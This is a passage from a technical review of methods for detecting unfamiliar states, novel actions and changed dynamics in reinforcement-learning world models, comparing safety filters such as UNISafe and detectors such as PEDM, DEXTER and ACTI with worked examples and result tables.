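Here r_t is the imagined reward, v is the critic's estimate, γ is the discount factor, λ is a fixed share of 0.95, and τ is the trust in the predicted transition. With τ = 1, this is the standard formula. In the earlier eight-step rollout, with a doubt of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4, the weight of the full eight-step return falls from 0.70 to 0.26. Most of the lost weight moves to the critic's estimates at steps 3 and 4.

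Wen and colleagues prove that this weighting does not change the value the critic converges to, which is the policy's value inside the learned model. If the model consistently predicts that the robot can drive through a wall, the critic will eventually learn a high value for that route. The weighting can only reduce the influence of such errors before the critic converges.

A harsher rule for choosing between plans multiplies each imagined reward by the trust accumulated up to that step. In a test in Crafter, a survival game, the agent imagined eight futures of 15 steps before every action. Weighting by trust changed the agent's choice at 43% of steps. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps, deaths fell from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, a 7% reduction (p = 0.041). The effect is modest, but both versions used the same agent and imagined futures, so the comparison isolates the scoring rule.

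### Handing over to a safe policy

Once the agent is acting in the real environment, an alarm is useful only if something safer can take over. Wen and colleagues tested a simple veto in a first-person maze. They set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of uncertainty scores on familiar frames. If the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row, the agent turns away and then resumes its normal policy.

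In one comparison, the far half of a dead end was repainted and the same agent ran with and without the veto. It reached its goal after 190 steps with the veto and 362 without. Over a larger set of walks on two altered maps, 143 of 145 vetoes happened inside a changed room. But the new paint left every wall in place, so the alarm responded to an unfamiliar appearance. The veto saved time in the first comparison because the repainted room was a dead end. If the goal had been inside that room, the veto would probably have delayed the agent.

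The doubt score also crossed its alarm threshold before each of 20 consecutive falls by a simulated cheetah, typically four steps ahead. The entropy of the same predictions warned of none of them. These counts cover only falls, so they do not give a false-alarm rate.

Turning away may not be enough if the agent is already moving too fast or holding something unstable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy's *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* addresses this with UNISafe, which checks every action that another policy or a human operator proposes and replaces any that could lead to a failure or to a state where the world model is unreliable.

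UNISafe trains an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the world model's next latent state. It scores each latent state and action with the entropy-based divergence described earlier. The ensemble is separate from the world model because training several complete world models would take a lot of compute, and Seo and colleagues found joint training less reliable.

Seo and colleagues used 100 held-out trajectories to calibrate the threshold ε in a simulated block task. They took the 95th percentile of the uncertainty scores within each trajectory and set ε to the 96th smallest of the 100 results. A new trajectory from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps exceed ε. Using each trajectory's maximum would have given a stricter guarantee, but they found that it set the threshold too high and missed too many anomalies.

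The next part is reachability analysis, which works out whether the robot can still avoid failure. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each latent state z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative in a known failure. UNISafe combines this with the uncertainty u of the transition that led to the state:

m(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The combined margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the uncertainty is above the threshold. The safety value V is then

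V(z, u) = min{m(z, u), max_a V(z′, u′)}

where z′ and u′ are the next latent state and its uncertainty after action a. V is the smallest margin the robot will meet if it always chooses the safest action. Suppose the corridor robot has a margin of 0.5 now. If it drives on into an unexplored stretch, the smallest later margin will be −0.2, and if it brakes, it will be 0.3. V is therefore min(0.5, 0.3) = 0.3. If the robot is moving too fast to stop in time, V is already negative, even though its present state has raised no alarm.

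UNISafe uses imagined rollouts to learn an approximation of V and a fallback policy trained to maximise it. During operation, it overrides a proposed action if its uncertainty exceeds ε or the value of the predicted next state is too low. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and requests human help.

The conformal guarantee applies only to trajectories like those in the log, but UNISafe changes the robot's actions and learns from imagined actions that may not appear in the log. Seo and colleagues do not claim a bound on the failure rate.

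### UNISafe in simulation and on a real robot

The simplest tests of UNISafe used a simulated car with three steering commands. In one, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and none that entered the failure region. With the calibrated threshold, UNISafe classified 5% of unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this share to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced this share to 3%, but UNISafe also recognised fewer of the safe states, 85% instead of 93%.

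In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the training data included 50 random trajectories, some of which hit it. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of runs, compared with 63% for LatentSafe, a similar filter based only on known failures. Over all starting positions, the rates were 97% and 98%. With 500 random trajectories in the training data, both filters classified states equally well, so uncertainty helped mainly when examples of failure were scarce. Seo and colleagues also used the car's true position, which may not be available on a real robot, to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map, where driving was safe but unfamiliar.

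In the block task, a simulated Franka arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with ordinary ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

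The version with ordinary variance failed slightly less often than UNISafe, although Seo and colleagues credit UNISafe with the lowest failure rate. That version had fewer failures because it intervened more and left many more trials unfinished. UNISafe's advantage is that it avoided most of the same failures while still completing the task.

They also trained a policy with a reward penalty based on the same uncertainty measure. It failed in 63% of trials without a filter and in 26% with the UNISafe filter, although a third of the filtered trials ran out of time. This suggests that a penalty during training is a weak substitute for checking actions during operation, but the penalty weight was fixed at 0.5, and a larger weight might have worked better.

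Seo and colleagues tested LatentSafe and UNISafe on a real Franka arm removing a block from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with LatentSafe, but in 8% with UNISafe, which overrode 19% of the actions. The calibration set had only 30 trajectories, and the blocks always started in nearly the same arrangement. UNISafe can flag very different towers as unfamiliar, but it cannot reliably filter actions on them.

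## How well can changed dynamics be detected once the real next state is seen?

Changed dynamics, such as those of the waxed corridor, are easier to detect once the real next state can be compared with the prediction. Detection is still difficult because some ordinary transitions are hard to predict, and prediction errors can rise or fall during an episode even when the dynamics haven't changed.

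### Prediction error as an alarm

Danesh and Fern tested this approach on seven simulated control tasks. A trained policy ran normally until a random moment, when either the sensors or the dynamics changed. Sensor faults included noise, drift and readings stuck at zero, while changes to the dynamics included wind, different gravity and altered motor power. They left out changes that made the policy fail almost at once, because a crash is easy to detect and the alarm would come too late.

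Their main detector uses five recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier observations. Each network samples eight possible next observations, and the score is the average distance between these 40 samples and the real observation. They compared this detector with three simpler ones. Averaged over all four detectors, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, but only between 0.77 and 0.83 for changed dynamics. Changed dynamics were harder to detect even though they tended to reduce the policy's reward more. The detectors raised false alarms on roughly one normal step in ten.

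Danesh and Fern also compared observations with predictions made 10 or 20 steps earlier. For changed dynamics, this worked slightly worse than predicting a single step ahead. The longer predictions helped with slow sensor drift, whose effect takes time to build up, but a detector that predicts 20 steps ahead needs at least 20 steps to raise an alarm.

Their networks predict from past observations alone, whereas PEDM, Haider and colleagues' five-network ensemble, also takes the action as an input. PEDM draws 200 samples from each network's predicted distribution and scores a transition by the squared error of the sample closest to the real next state. One close sample is therefore enough for a transition to count as normal. If a robot's position varies by 10 centimetres on a wet patch, some of the 1,000 samples will probably land near the real position, whereas the average error would be large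 even though the outcome is ordinary.

Haider and colleagues disturbed four simulated robots by changing their masses, altering their actions or pushing them. For severe disturbances, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96. The action matters because it can keep the state familiar despite a disturbance. In the pole-balancing task, the policy corrected most of the disturbance and lost only 2% of its reward, so the robot stayed in familiar states. Four scores that measured how unusual the state was had AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.49 on this task, compared with 0.96 for PEDM.

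Haider and colleagues also tried using the variance of PEDM's samples as the score, which does not require the real next state. AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.74. They suspect that the networks often make the same confident mistake. A change in the dynamics also leaves the query unchanged, so the variance is unlikely to rise until the robot reaches unfamiliar states.

PEDM did little better than chance on disturbances of about 1%, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.58. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because such small changes barely affected the policy. Their alarm threshold is a bigger practical problem because it is the highest error on held-out normal data, which tends to rise with more data. On HalfCheetah, which had the longest episodes and therefore the most validation data, even the mean error worked better as a threshold. A conformal quantile avoids this problem because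 it does not depend on the largest error.

### Patterns over time, and mismatches in latent space

A sequence of observations can be abnormal even when each one looks normal. For example, a sensor's noise may stop jumping at random and start to wander slowly, while every reading stays within its usual range. Nasvytis and colleagues created tests with disturbances that are correlated over time and developed a detector, DEXTER.

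DEXTER computes a large set of statistics over a window of recent values for each state variable, then scores each variable's statistics with a separate isolation forest. An isolation forest divides the data at random thresholds and counts how many divisions it takes to separate a point from the rest, with unusual points needing fewer. A variant called DEXTER+C adds up evidence from successive scores, so that a small but lasting change can trigger an alarm. Neither version uses the action, so if a robot slows down, neither can tell whether its wheels are slipping or it was commanded to drive more slowly.

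For camera images, a detector can compare latent states. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (ICML 2025) sets a bound on the mismatch between the state the world model predicted and the one it infers from the new image. The paper reports better results than both traditional novelty detectors and detectors designed for reinforcement learning. The method also counts sudden changes in appearance as novelties, so a repainted wall could trigger it as well as a slippery floor, and an operator would still have to find out which had changed.

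### A detection guarantee with a missing assumption

Prashant and colleagues reconstruct the next state s′ instead of predicting it. They use conditional variational autoencoders, which compress s′ into a random code and then decode it, with the current state s as an extra input. Transitions that were common in training should have small reconstruction errors. They train five of these networks and raise an alarm only if all five errors reach the threshold.

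The networks do not receive the action. With a fixed policy, this loses little information because the state largely determines the action. But if the policy changed, the detector could raise alarms even though the dynamics had stayed the same.

The table shows AUROC in changed environments. Each value averages the results for altered physical parameters, such as gravity, and for random disturbances of the action.

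| Task | Prashant and colleagues | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| CartPole | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

The autoencoders had the best average on all four tasks, but DEXTER was better at detecting disturbed actions on three of them. PEDM scored lower than in Haider and colleagues' tests, possibly because Prashant and colleagues chose the new parameters at random from a wide range that includes values close to those used in training.

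They also claim that their method guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, meaning that it catches at least that share of anomalies. However, they set the threshold using only errors from the training environment, at the value below which a share δ of those normal errors fall. With δ = 0.1, a single autoencoder would therefore flag about 90% of normal transitions.

A single autoencoder would also catch at least 90% of anomalies if anomalies tend to have errors at least as large as those of normal transitions. Calibration on normal data cannot test this assumption. Requiring all five autoencoders to flag a transition lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, which falls to 59% of normal transitions if the autoencoders' errors are independent. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the results in the table are unaffected.

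### Comparing scores at the same moment

Danesh and Fern, like Haider and colleagues, calculate AUROC within episodes, comparing scores after the change with scores before it. This can be misleading if the score drifts even in a normal episode. Haider and colleagues noticed this drift in pole balancing, where the robot moves briefly at the start and then settles. The opening movement is rare in the training data, so density scores are already high before the disturbance. This explains AUROC values far below 0.5, such as the 0.27 mentioned earlier.

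*OOD-RL-Bench*, a July 2026 preprint, uses matched-time evaluation instead. It compares scores from after the change with scores from the same time steps of a clean run that uses the same random seed.

For example, suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, a fault begins at step 167, and the detector's score in a clean run is the step number divided by 100. If the fault has no effect, the faulty run has the same scores. Every score from step 167 on is higher than every earlier one, so the within-episode AUROC is 1. Matched-time evaluation instead compares the two runs at the same step. Both scores are 3.0 at step 300, for instance, and they are equal at every other step too, so the AUROC is 0.5.

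One detector in the benchmark measures how quickly nearby trajectories move apart. On a simulated lunar lander, its average AUROC was 0.90 within episodes but 0.54 with matched times. In a later preprint, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested fifteen detectors for this problem. They took clean episodes and labelled the last two-thirds as anomalous. Eight detectors, including PEDM, detected this non-existent anomaly.

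Matched-time evaluation removes this bias, but drift can still lower AUROC because it pools scores from all time steps after the change. Suppose the fault in the example adds 0.4 to every score. Each faulty score is then higher than its clean counterpart, yet AUROC is only about 0.61, because clean scores late in the episode exceed faulty scores from earlier. A detector can avoid this by subtracting the normal score for each time step.

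A fault during a live run also makes the faulty and clean runs drift apart, so detecting either the fault or its consequences improves a detector's score. For example, a lander with a stuck engine control keeps firing the wrong engine and soon reaches unusual states. The best detector of this fault in the benchmark was a density score, with an AUROC of 0.919.

### ACTI: predicting forwards and backwards

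Mittag and colleagues also propose a detector called ACTI. It addresses an ambiguity in prediction error, which can be large because the dynamics have changed or because a transition is always hard to predict, such as when a foot hits the ground.

ACTI uses two models. The forward model predicts the change in state, s′ − s, from the state and the action. The reverse model starts from the next state and the same action, and predicts the step back to s. ACTI fits a Gaussian distribution to each model's errors on clean data, which gives the log-likelihood of each observed transition in both directions. It then takes the difference:

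i_t = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

If a foot hitting the ground is equally hard to predict in both directions, both likelihoods fall and the difference stays near its usual value. ACTI measures how far the difference is from normal at that point in the episode:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of i_t at step t, estimated from 20 clean episodes. The absolute value matters because an anomaly can raise or lower the difference. In one test on Breakout, a simple video game, AUROC was 0.922 with this formula but close to 0.5 for the raw difference and for its negative.

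The final score is the average of z_t over the last 20 steps. Suppose z_t averages 0.8 in a clean run, a fault raises it to 3, and the alarm threshold is 1.2. Each faulty step adds (3 − 0.8) / 20 = 0.11 to the average, so the alarm goes off on the fourth faulty step.

Mittag and colleagues compared ACTI with fourteen other detectors on six tasks: Breakout, the lunar lander, a two-link pendulum and three simulated running or walking robots. They trained ten policies for each task and counted each policy, rather than each episode, as one repetition. Before running any detector, they chose the strength of each anomaly by its effect on the trajectories, so the choice could not favour a particular method.

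ACTI had the highest average matched-time AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. At the threshold that caught 95% of anomalous steps, ACTI flagged 13% of normal ones and PEDM flagged 22%. The AUROC gap between them was largest for the weakest anomalies, where ACTI reached 0.923 and PEDM 0.827. ACTI also took less than two microseconds to score a transition, compared with 222 for PEDM and about 18,000 for DEXTER. ACTI and PEDM raised alarms about equally quickly, with average delays of 11.1 and 12.5 steps.

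### What produced the improvement?

Mittag and colleagues also tested the parts of ACTI separately. The table shows how they affect AUROC and the delay before an alarm. The first two rows are for medium-strength anomalies, and the others average all strengths.

| Change to the detector | Effect on AUROC | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of one | +0.040 | 4.0 steps longer |
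| Calibrating each time step separately | +0.009 | 16.4 steps shorter |
| Giving both models the action | +0.010 | 6.4 steps shorter |
| Adding the reverse model | −0.002 | 2.2 steps longer |

Adding the reverse model, the idea behind the method, did not help. It made no statistically significant difference to AUROC, and the forward model alone raised alarms sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the reverse model. They suggest that calibrating each time step may already correct for transitions that are always hard to predict. The two models also learn from the same data, so their errors may be too similar for the comparison to add much.

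Smoothing had the largest effect on AUROC, which complicates the comparison with PEDM. PEDM scores each step on its own, and its deficit of 0.041 is about as large as the gain from smoothing. PEDM might therefore do nearly as well with a 20-step average, although the two figures cover different ranges of anomalies. A fair test would give both detectors the same smoothing and calibration.

The gain from including actions also depends on how it is measured. In an early pilot with one policy and within-episode comparison, the gain was 0.09, nine times the final estimate. The final gain is small partly because the tested policies nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so the state already reveals most of what the action would add. The action might matter more with a planner that tries unusual actions, but Mittag and colleagues did not test this.

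### How much of this evidence concerns dynamics?

The headline average of 0.958 is mostly evidence about detecting faulty sensors. It covers only four of the nine kinds of anomaly, because the others did not meet the study's criteria on every task. Three of the four alter the recorded observations after the run, by adding noise, setting readings to zero or shifting them all. Only the fourth, an actuator that gets stuck, affects what happens during the run.

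Results for changed dynamics are weaker. On the lunar lander, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.805 when every movement was larger than normal, and 0.724 when this change came on gradually. PEDM was about as good, with 0.790 and 0.729. On the two-link pendulum, ACTI reached 0.96 for the sudden change.

Another test changes the effect of one action, or of a limited range of actions. In Breakout, ACTI scored about 0.90 both with and without actions, although this test should favour detectors that use the action. PEDM scored 0.60. On the two-link pendulum, no detector scored above 0.65. For the lunar lander in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the best score was 0.636 when only the main engine's effect changed.

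The AUROCs in both studies can understate how well a detector recognises changed transitions, because every step after the change is labelled anomalous, including steps where the agent uses an unaffected action. Suppose the altered action makes up 30% of steps and the other steps look normal. A detector that perfectly recognises each altered transition would then reach an AUROC of only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Averaging over 20 steps can raise the anomaly score between uses of the altered action, which may be why both versions of ACTI beat PEDM in Breakout.

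### Widening the safety margin after an error

A robot can also use past prediction errors to decide how cautious to be on the next step. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, a preprint from September, add this to a filter that overrides unsafe actions. Like Seo and colleagues' UNISafe, their filter uses a learned safety value V(z), which is low when the robot may be unable to avoid failure. Instead of checking V only at the predicted next latent state ẑ, it finds the lowest value nearby:

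V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

A fallback policy takes over if V̄ is at or below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the corridor robot's predicted state has a value of 0.3. If q is small, the robot carries on. If recent predictions have been poor, q may be large enough to include states closer to the wall that have a value of 0.1, in which case the fallback policy takes over.

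The radius q is a quantile of the errors observed so far, and the filter adjusts which quantile it uses after every step. In Cao and Bansal's experiments, the filter is set to cover 80% of errors. The quantile level rises by four percentage points when an error exceeds the radius and falls by one point otherwise, so one miss balances four successes. Conformal calibration on earlier trajectories sets an upper limit on the radius.

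Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it away from an obstacle. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed. A third filter, which compares the safety value with an estimate from the next step, also failed to react in time because both numbers came from the same incorrect world model.

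The opposite problem appeared when a simulated robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal changed the time step of the world model or gave it delayed observations. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished. Its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold, and each time the safety policy took over, until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that disagreement is more common in this task because the images, actions and contacts are more varied, but they did not test this. Their own filter had the highest success rate under these changes, with far fewer failures than the two filters that do not use ensemble disagreement.

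Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that throws a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. Each trial replayed a recorded sequence of actions, and a filter could intervene. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and their filter prevented many failures. The jerk is an unfamiliar action, which an ensemble can detect before its effect is observed. When the observations were ten steps old, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failed trajectories as theirs. These replays cannot show whether UNISafe would also stall the real arm, because the recorded actions continue regardless of how the arm responds.

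The method guarantees a limit on the share of steps where the prediction error exceeds the radius, but it gives no guarantee about accidents. With the settings for the globe task, the limit is 0.3 + 17/T for a run of T steps, so in a 100-step run the error may exceed the radius on up to 47% of steps. The guarantee holds for at least 95% of trajectories if new trajectories resemble the calibration data, but the filter's own interventions can break that condition.

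Cao and Bansal call their filter "reactive" and acknowledge that it has no formal safety guarantee. It helps in the slippery zone because the car's model makes several bad predictions before the car reaches the obstacle. But if the corridor robot's model has been accurate until it predicts that the robot can drive through a wall, the first large error comes when the robot hits the wall.

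## Why do transition models err on novel actions without raising an alarm?

A detector that must stop a bad action before the first error can use only the query and the prediction, and the prediction can look ordinary even when the action is new and the error is large.

Suppose a robot moves along a straight rail with a charging dock at position 0. Its position s is in metres, and an action a moves it by a metres, so the true rule is

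s′ = s + a

The log covers positions from −2 to 2, but the controller that produced it always drove the robot halfway back to the dock. Every logged action is therefore a = −s/2, and every logged next state is s/2. Any model of the form

f(s, a) = s/2 + c(s/2 + a)

fits this log perfectly, because the bracket is zero on every logged transition. The number c is the strength of the model's response to the action. With c = 1, the model is right everywhere. With c = 0, it ignores the action and always predicts that the robot will go halfway back to the dock.

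A planner now evaluates driving the robot one metre further from the dock, starting at position 1. The robot would end up at 2, but the model predicts 0.5 + 1.5c. Three models with c = −0.05, 0 and 0.05 predict 0.425, 0.5 and 0.575. The average prediction is wrong by 1.5 metres, but the standard deviation of the predictions is only 0.06 metres.

The training loss is the same for every c, so minimizing it does not favor c = 1. If a linear model starts with both weights at zero, gradient descent stops at c = −0.2. This model predicts that the robot ends up nearer the dock if it drives away than if it drives halfway back. Other models that start with small weights end up with c close to −0.2. The spread of an ensemble then depends on how much the starting weights varied, not on how wrong the models are.

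A score based only on the predicted next state misses this error, because the logged next states fill the range from −1 to 1 and a prediction of 0.5 has close neighbours. Ensemble disagreement can miss it too. The three models in this idealised example agree exactly on logged queries, so even a disagreement of 0.06 metres would stand out. But real networks don't fit a log exactly, and if they normally disagree by up to 0.1 metres on held-out queries, a threshold calibrated on those queries would accept it.

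A density over (s, a) detects the novel action. All logged pairs lie on the line a = −s/2, and the pair (1, 1) is 1.34 away from it. Position 1 and action 1 both appear in the log, but never together (action 1 was taken at position −2), so a detector that checked position and action separately would find nothing unusual. The density score would raise an alarm even if c were 1 and the prediction were perfect, because it measures how well the log covers a pair rather than how large the prediction error is.

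### Weak response to the action

*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, a 2026 preprint by Yu, Li and colleagues, studies this failure under the name control insensitivity ("control" is another word for action). It measures a model's response with the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that relates each coordinate of the action to each coordinate of the predicted next latent state. In the rail example, the Jacobian is the single number c.

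Their main test uses a simulated car that drives at 1 metre per second and must avoid a disc with a radius of 0.4 metres. The car controls only how fast it turns. They trained DreamerV3 only on overhead images of collision-free trajectories with expert and random steering.

The log leaves out collisions, so steering varies little near the obstacle, where many other choices would have ended in a crash. This area also has the most data, so a density over positions alone would rate it as the best supported. The model responded weakly to steering there and in the outer areas where data were sparse, even though a given change in steering changes the car's heading by the same amount everywhere in the simulator.

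Yu and colleagues also checked whether the images failed to show the effect of steering. They changed the steering in the simulator, encoded the resulting image, and measured how far the latent state had moved. The transition model's predicted latent state moved less, and the gap widened with larger steering changes. The encoder had therefore captured an effect that the transition model underestimated.

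### How far can an action stray unnoticed?

Yu and colleagues prove a condition under which a detector is certain to accept a bad prediction. It compares a novel action with a logged action in the same state, where d is the distance between the two actions. The condition uses these quantities:

- The true next state moves by at least m per unit of d, and the prediction moves by at most L, which is smaller than m.
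- The score depends only on the predicted next state, and changes by at most K per unit of change in the prediction.
- At the logged action, the prediction error is ε₀ and the score is γ below the alarm threshold.

If these limits hold over the distances in question, the detector accepts every action with

(E + ε₀) / (m − L) < d ≤ γ / (K L)

even though the prediction error is larger than E.

In the proof, the action moves a distance d from the logged action. This raises the score by at most K L d, so there is no alarm while K L d ≤ γ. The same move changes the true next state by at least m d and the prediction by at most L d, so the error is at least (m − L)d − ε₀.

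For the robot at position 1, the logged action is −0.5 and the novel action is 1, so d = 1.5. The true response is m = 1, the model with c = 0.05 has L = 0.05, and its prediction at the logged action is exact. The error is therefore at least (m − L)d = 0.95d, which exceeds 1 metre once d is above 1.05. A nearest-neighbour distance has K = 1, so if the score at the logged action is 0.1 below the threshold, the detector accepts every action up to d = 0.1/(KL) = 2. Between d = 1.05 and d = 2, which includes the novel action, the model errs by more than 1 metre and the detector raises no alarm.

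With c = 0.5, acceptance is certain only up to d = 0.2, but the error does not reach 1 metre until d = 2. The condition therefore identifies no errors of that size, though smaller ones can still go unnoticed. For example, from position 1 with a = 0.4, this model predicts 0.95, which is within the range of logged next states, but the true result is 1.4. The condition can prove that some silent errors exist, but it can't rule them out for a detector.

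If the score also depends directly on the action, the upper limit becomes γ / (K_a + K L), where K_a is the most the score can change per unit change in the action. With K_a = 1, acceptance in the first example is certain only up to d = 0.095. A score that includes the action can therefore change even when the model's prediction does not.

### Three scores on an unresponsive model

Yu and colleagues took logged states near the obstacle, changed the steering by increasing amounts, and tracked three scores.

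The nearest-neighbour score measured how far the predicted next state was from the model's predictions for the training data. The average score stayed below the threshold that accepts 90% of normal cases, however large the change in steering.

The flow-matching score used only the length of the noise value, and the flow took the latent state and the action as extra inputs. This score responded most strongly of the three, but it still failed to flag an unsafe steering command in one of the paper's examples.

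Average disagreement among the ensemble's ten networks rose as the steering changed, but for some individual states it fell. One likely reason is that the networks were trained to match the finished world model's outputs instead of the real next states. If the world model ignores steering, all ten networks learn from targets that ignore it. Separately trained world models would avoid this shared source of error, but the rail example shows that they can still make the same mistake.

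None of these scores measures how common the action is in the current state. The flow and the ensemble take the action as input, but both were trained to model the next state. A nearest-neighbour search over pairs of latent state and action would have been a useful comparison, because it can flag a new action without relying on the prediction.

### Making the model respond

Yu and colleagues instead change how the world model is trained. They add a penalty to the usual loss:

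λ × average of max(0, g − ‖J‖²)

Here ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, g is a target, and λ is a weight. The penalty is zero once the response is strong enough. For the simulated car, the first 100,000 of 200,000 training steps run without the penalty. After that, it applies only to the 30% of logged transitions with the closest neighbours, because forcing a strong response where data are sparse could make predictions worse. Training with the penalty took 27.6 hours, compared with 23.1 without it.

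The penalty needs no data on new actions, but it can't determine what they do. In the rail example, ‖J‖² is c², so with g = 1 the penalty is zero at both c = 1 and c = −1. If c starts at 0.05, it moves towards 1, and if it starts at −0.05, it moves towards −1. In the second case, the model predicts −1 for the novel action, 3 metres from the true result. A check on the predicted next state would still accept this prediction, because −1 is within the logged range.

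But these two models now predict 2 and −1, so an ensemble of them would disagree strongly. This suggests that the penalty could help most with several separately trained world models. Yu and colleagues' ensemble imitates a single model, so it cannot benefit this way.

The correct model, with c = 1, predicts 2, which is outside the range of logged next states, so the nearest-neighbour score raises an alarm about an accurate prediction. Yu and colleagues state that they aim to make unsupported actions detectable, not to predict their effects accurately.

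In world models with discrete codes, the Jacobian is computed from the logits, so a logit shift that varies with the action also increases ‖J‖² without making the prediction respond to the action.

### Results with the penalty

In the car test, a random controller proposed steering commands. If a command scored above the threshold, the filter replaced it with the lowest-scoring alternative from a sample. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs that ended without a collision. The last two columns are for world models trained to make the action recoverable from two successive latent states, using either squared error or a Gaussian likelihood.

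| Score | Ordinary model | Penalty on best-supported 30% | Penalty on all data | Action recovery, squared error | Action recovery, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 60.0 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 49.5 |
| Flow matching | 91.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 90.5 |
| Ensemble | 38.0 | 44.0 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 34.5 |

The improvement with nearest neighbours is too large to be due to chance, but the ensemble's improvement could be due to chance. The choice of score mattered more than the penalty, since flow matching with the ordinary model did better than nearest neighbours with the penalty. The model's error on logged actions fell only from 0.0629 to 0.0614, so the benefit probably came from how the model responds to other actions.

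The second test used the block task from the UNISafe experiments, in which a simulated arm pulls the middle block out of a stack. Both filters combined ensemble disagreement with reachability analysis. With the same policy throughout, 24% of 1,000 trials failed without a filter, 20% with a filter based on the ordinary model, and 15% with one based on the penalised model. The two filters overrode similar shares of actions, 24% and 27%.

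Yu and colleagues also trained a policy inside each world model. Failures fell from 11.8% to 4.7%, but unfinished trials rose from 1.3% to 5.3%. Some of the improvement may come from a better policy instead of better detection. The target g also needed tuning. Raising it from 8 to 12 increased failures to 12.8%, slightly more than without the penalty.

The final test used a four-legged robot with three commands (turn left, go straight and turn right) and a log of one hour of driving without collisions. When a random controller proposed the commands, the share of safe runs rose from 24% to 38% with nearest neighbours, from 90% to 100% with flow matching, and from 15% to 75% with the ensemble. The preprint reports 50 trials, but 15% and 75% of 50 are not whole numbers, so the number of trials behind the ensemble figures is unclear. Changes in the camera view also affect ensemble disagreement,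 so it is hard to attribute the improvement to novel actions alone.

All these results measure how well a complete filter worked. They do not include an AUROC or the share of accepted predictions with large errors.

### Models that reproduce the logged behaviour

Other studies find similar errors in different models but don't test whether a detector would flag them. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested world models on new goals in familiar environments. They checked that each part of the state and each action stayed within the range of the training data, so that mainly their combinations were new.

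They also prove a general version of the rail example. If a log always pairs a state s with the action π(s), a model can ignore the action it receives, always predict the result of π(s), and still have no training error. If the logged actions vary, a model that ignores them can still predict the average outcome of the logged behaviour.

Nam and colleagues looked for this effect in a model called LeWorldModel. They kept the state fixed, gave the model nine alternative actions, and measured how much its internal representation changed. It changed less where the experts' behaviour was most predictable. In Push-T, for example, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, experts who are far from the block nearly always move towards it. A weak response is what we would expect from the rail example, but it does not prove that a prediction is wrong.

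The planning results are less clear. The table shows success rates for models trained only on the original Push-T task. The Sensorimotor World Model has a similar design to LeWorldModel but also learns to recover actions from successive latent states. The last column shows results for the same type of predictor as LeWorldModel's, but with the true positions and angles as input instead of images.

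| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | Predictor given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block to the target | 84.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Reach a corner without touching the block | 27.3% | 85.3% | 100% |
| Place the block across the target | 46.0% | 32.0% | 70.7% |
| Push the block away from the target | 56.7% | 50.7% | 81.3% |

LeWorldModel did badly when the agent had to avoid the block, but the predictor given the true state succeeded every time. The log must therefore have contained enough varied movement to learn how actions move the agent, so LeWorldModel's failure probably comes at least partly from how it represents unfamiliar arrangements in images.

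Tasks that involve contact provide stronger evidence of a problem with the dynamics. When the block had to lie across the target, the one-step squared error of the predictor with the true state rose about 476-fold, from roughly 0.000005 to 0.0024. The ratio is large partly because the original error was so small, but success also fell by 22 percentage points.

Nam and colleagues fitted a density to the combined states and actions, but used it to measure how new each task was. They did not test whether low density would have predicted the errors.

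### Copying the result of another action

Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, looked more closely at what models predict for unseen actions. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states, in which actions obey a rule such as "left undoes right". They trained models on 95% of the transitions. The other 5% followed logically from those transitions and the rule. For example, if moving left from state 1 leads to state 2, moving right from state 2 must lead back to state 1.

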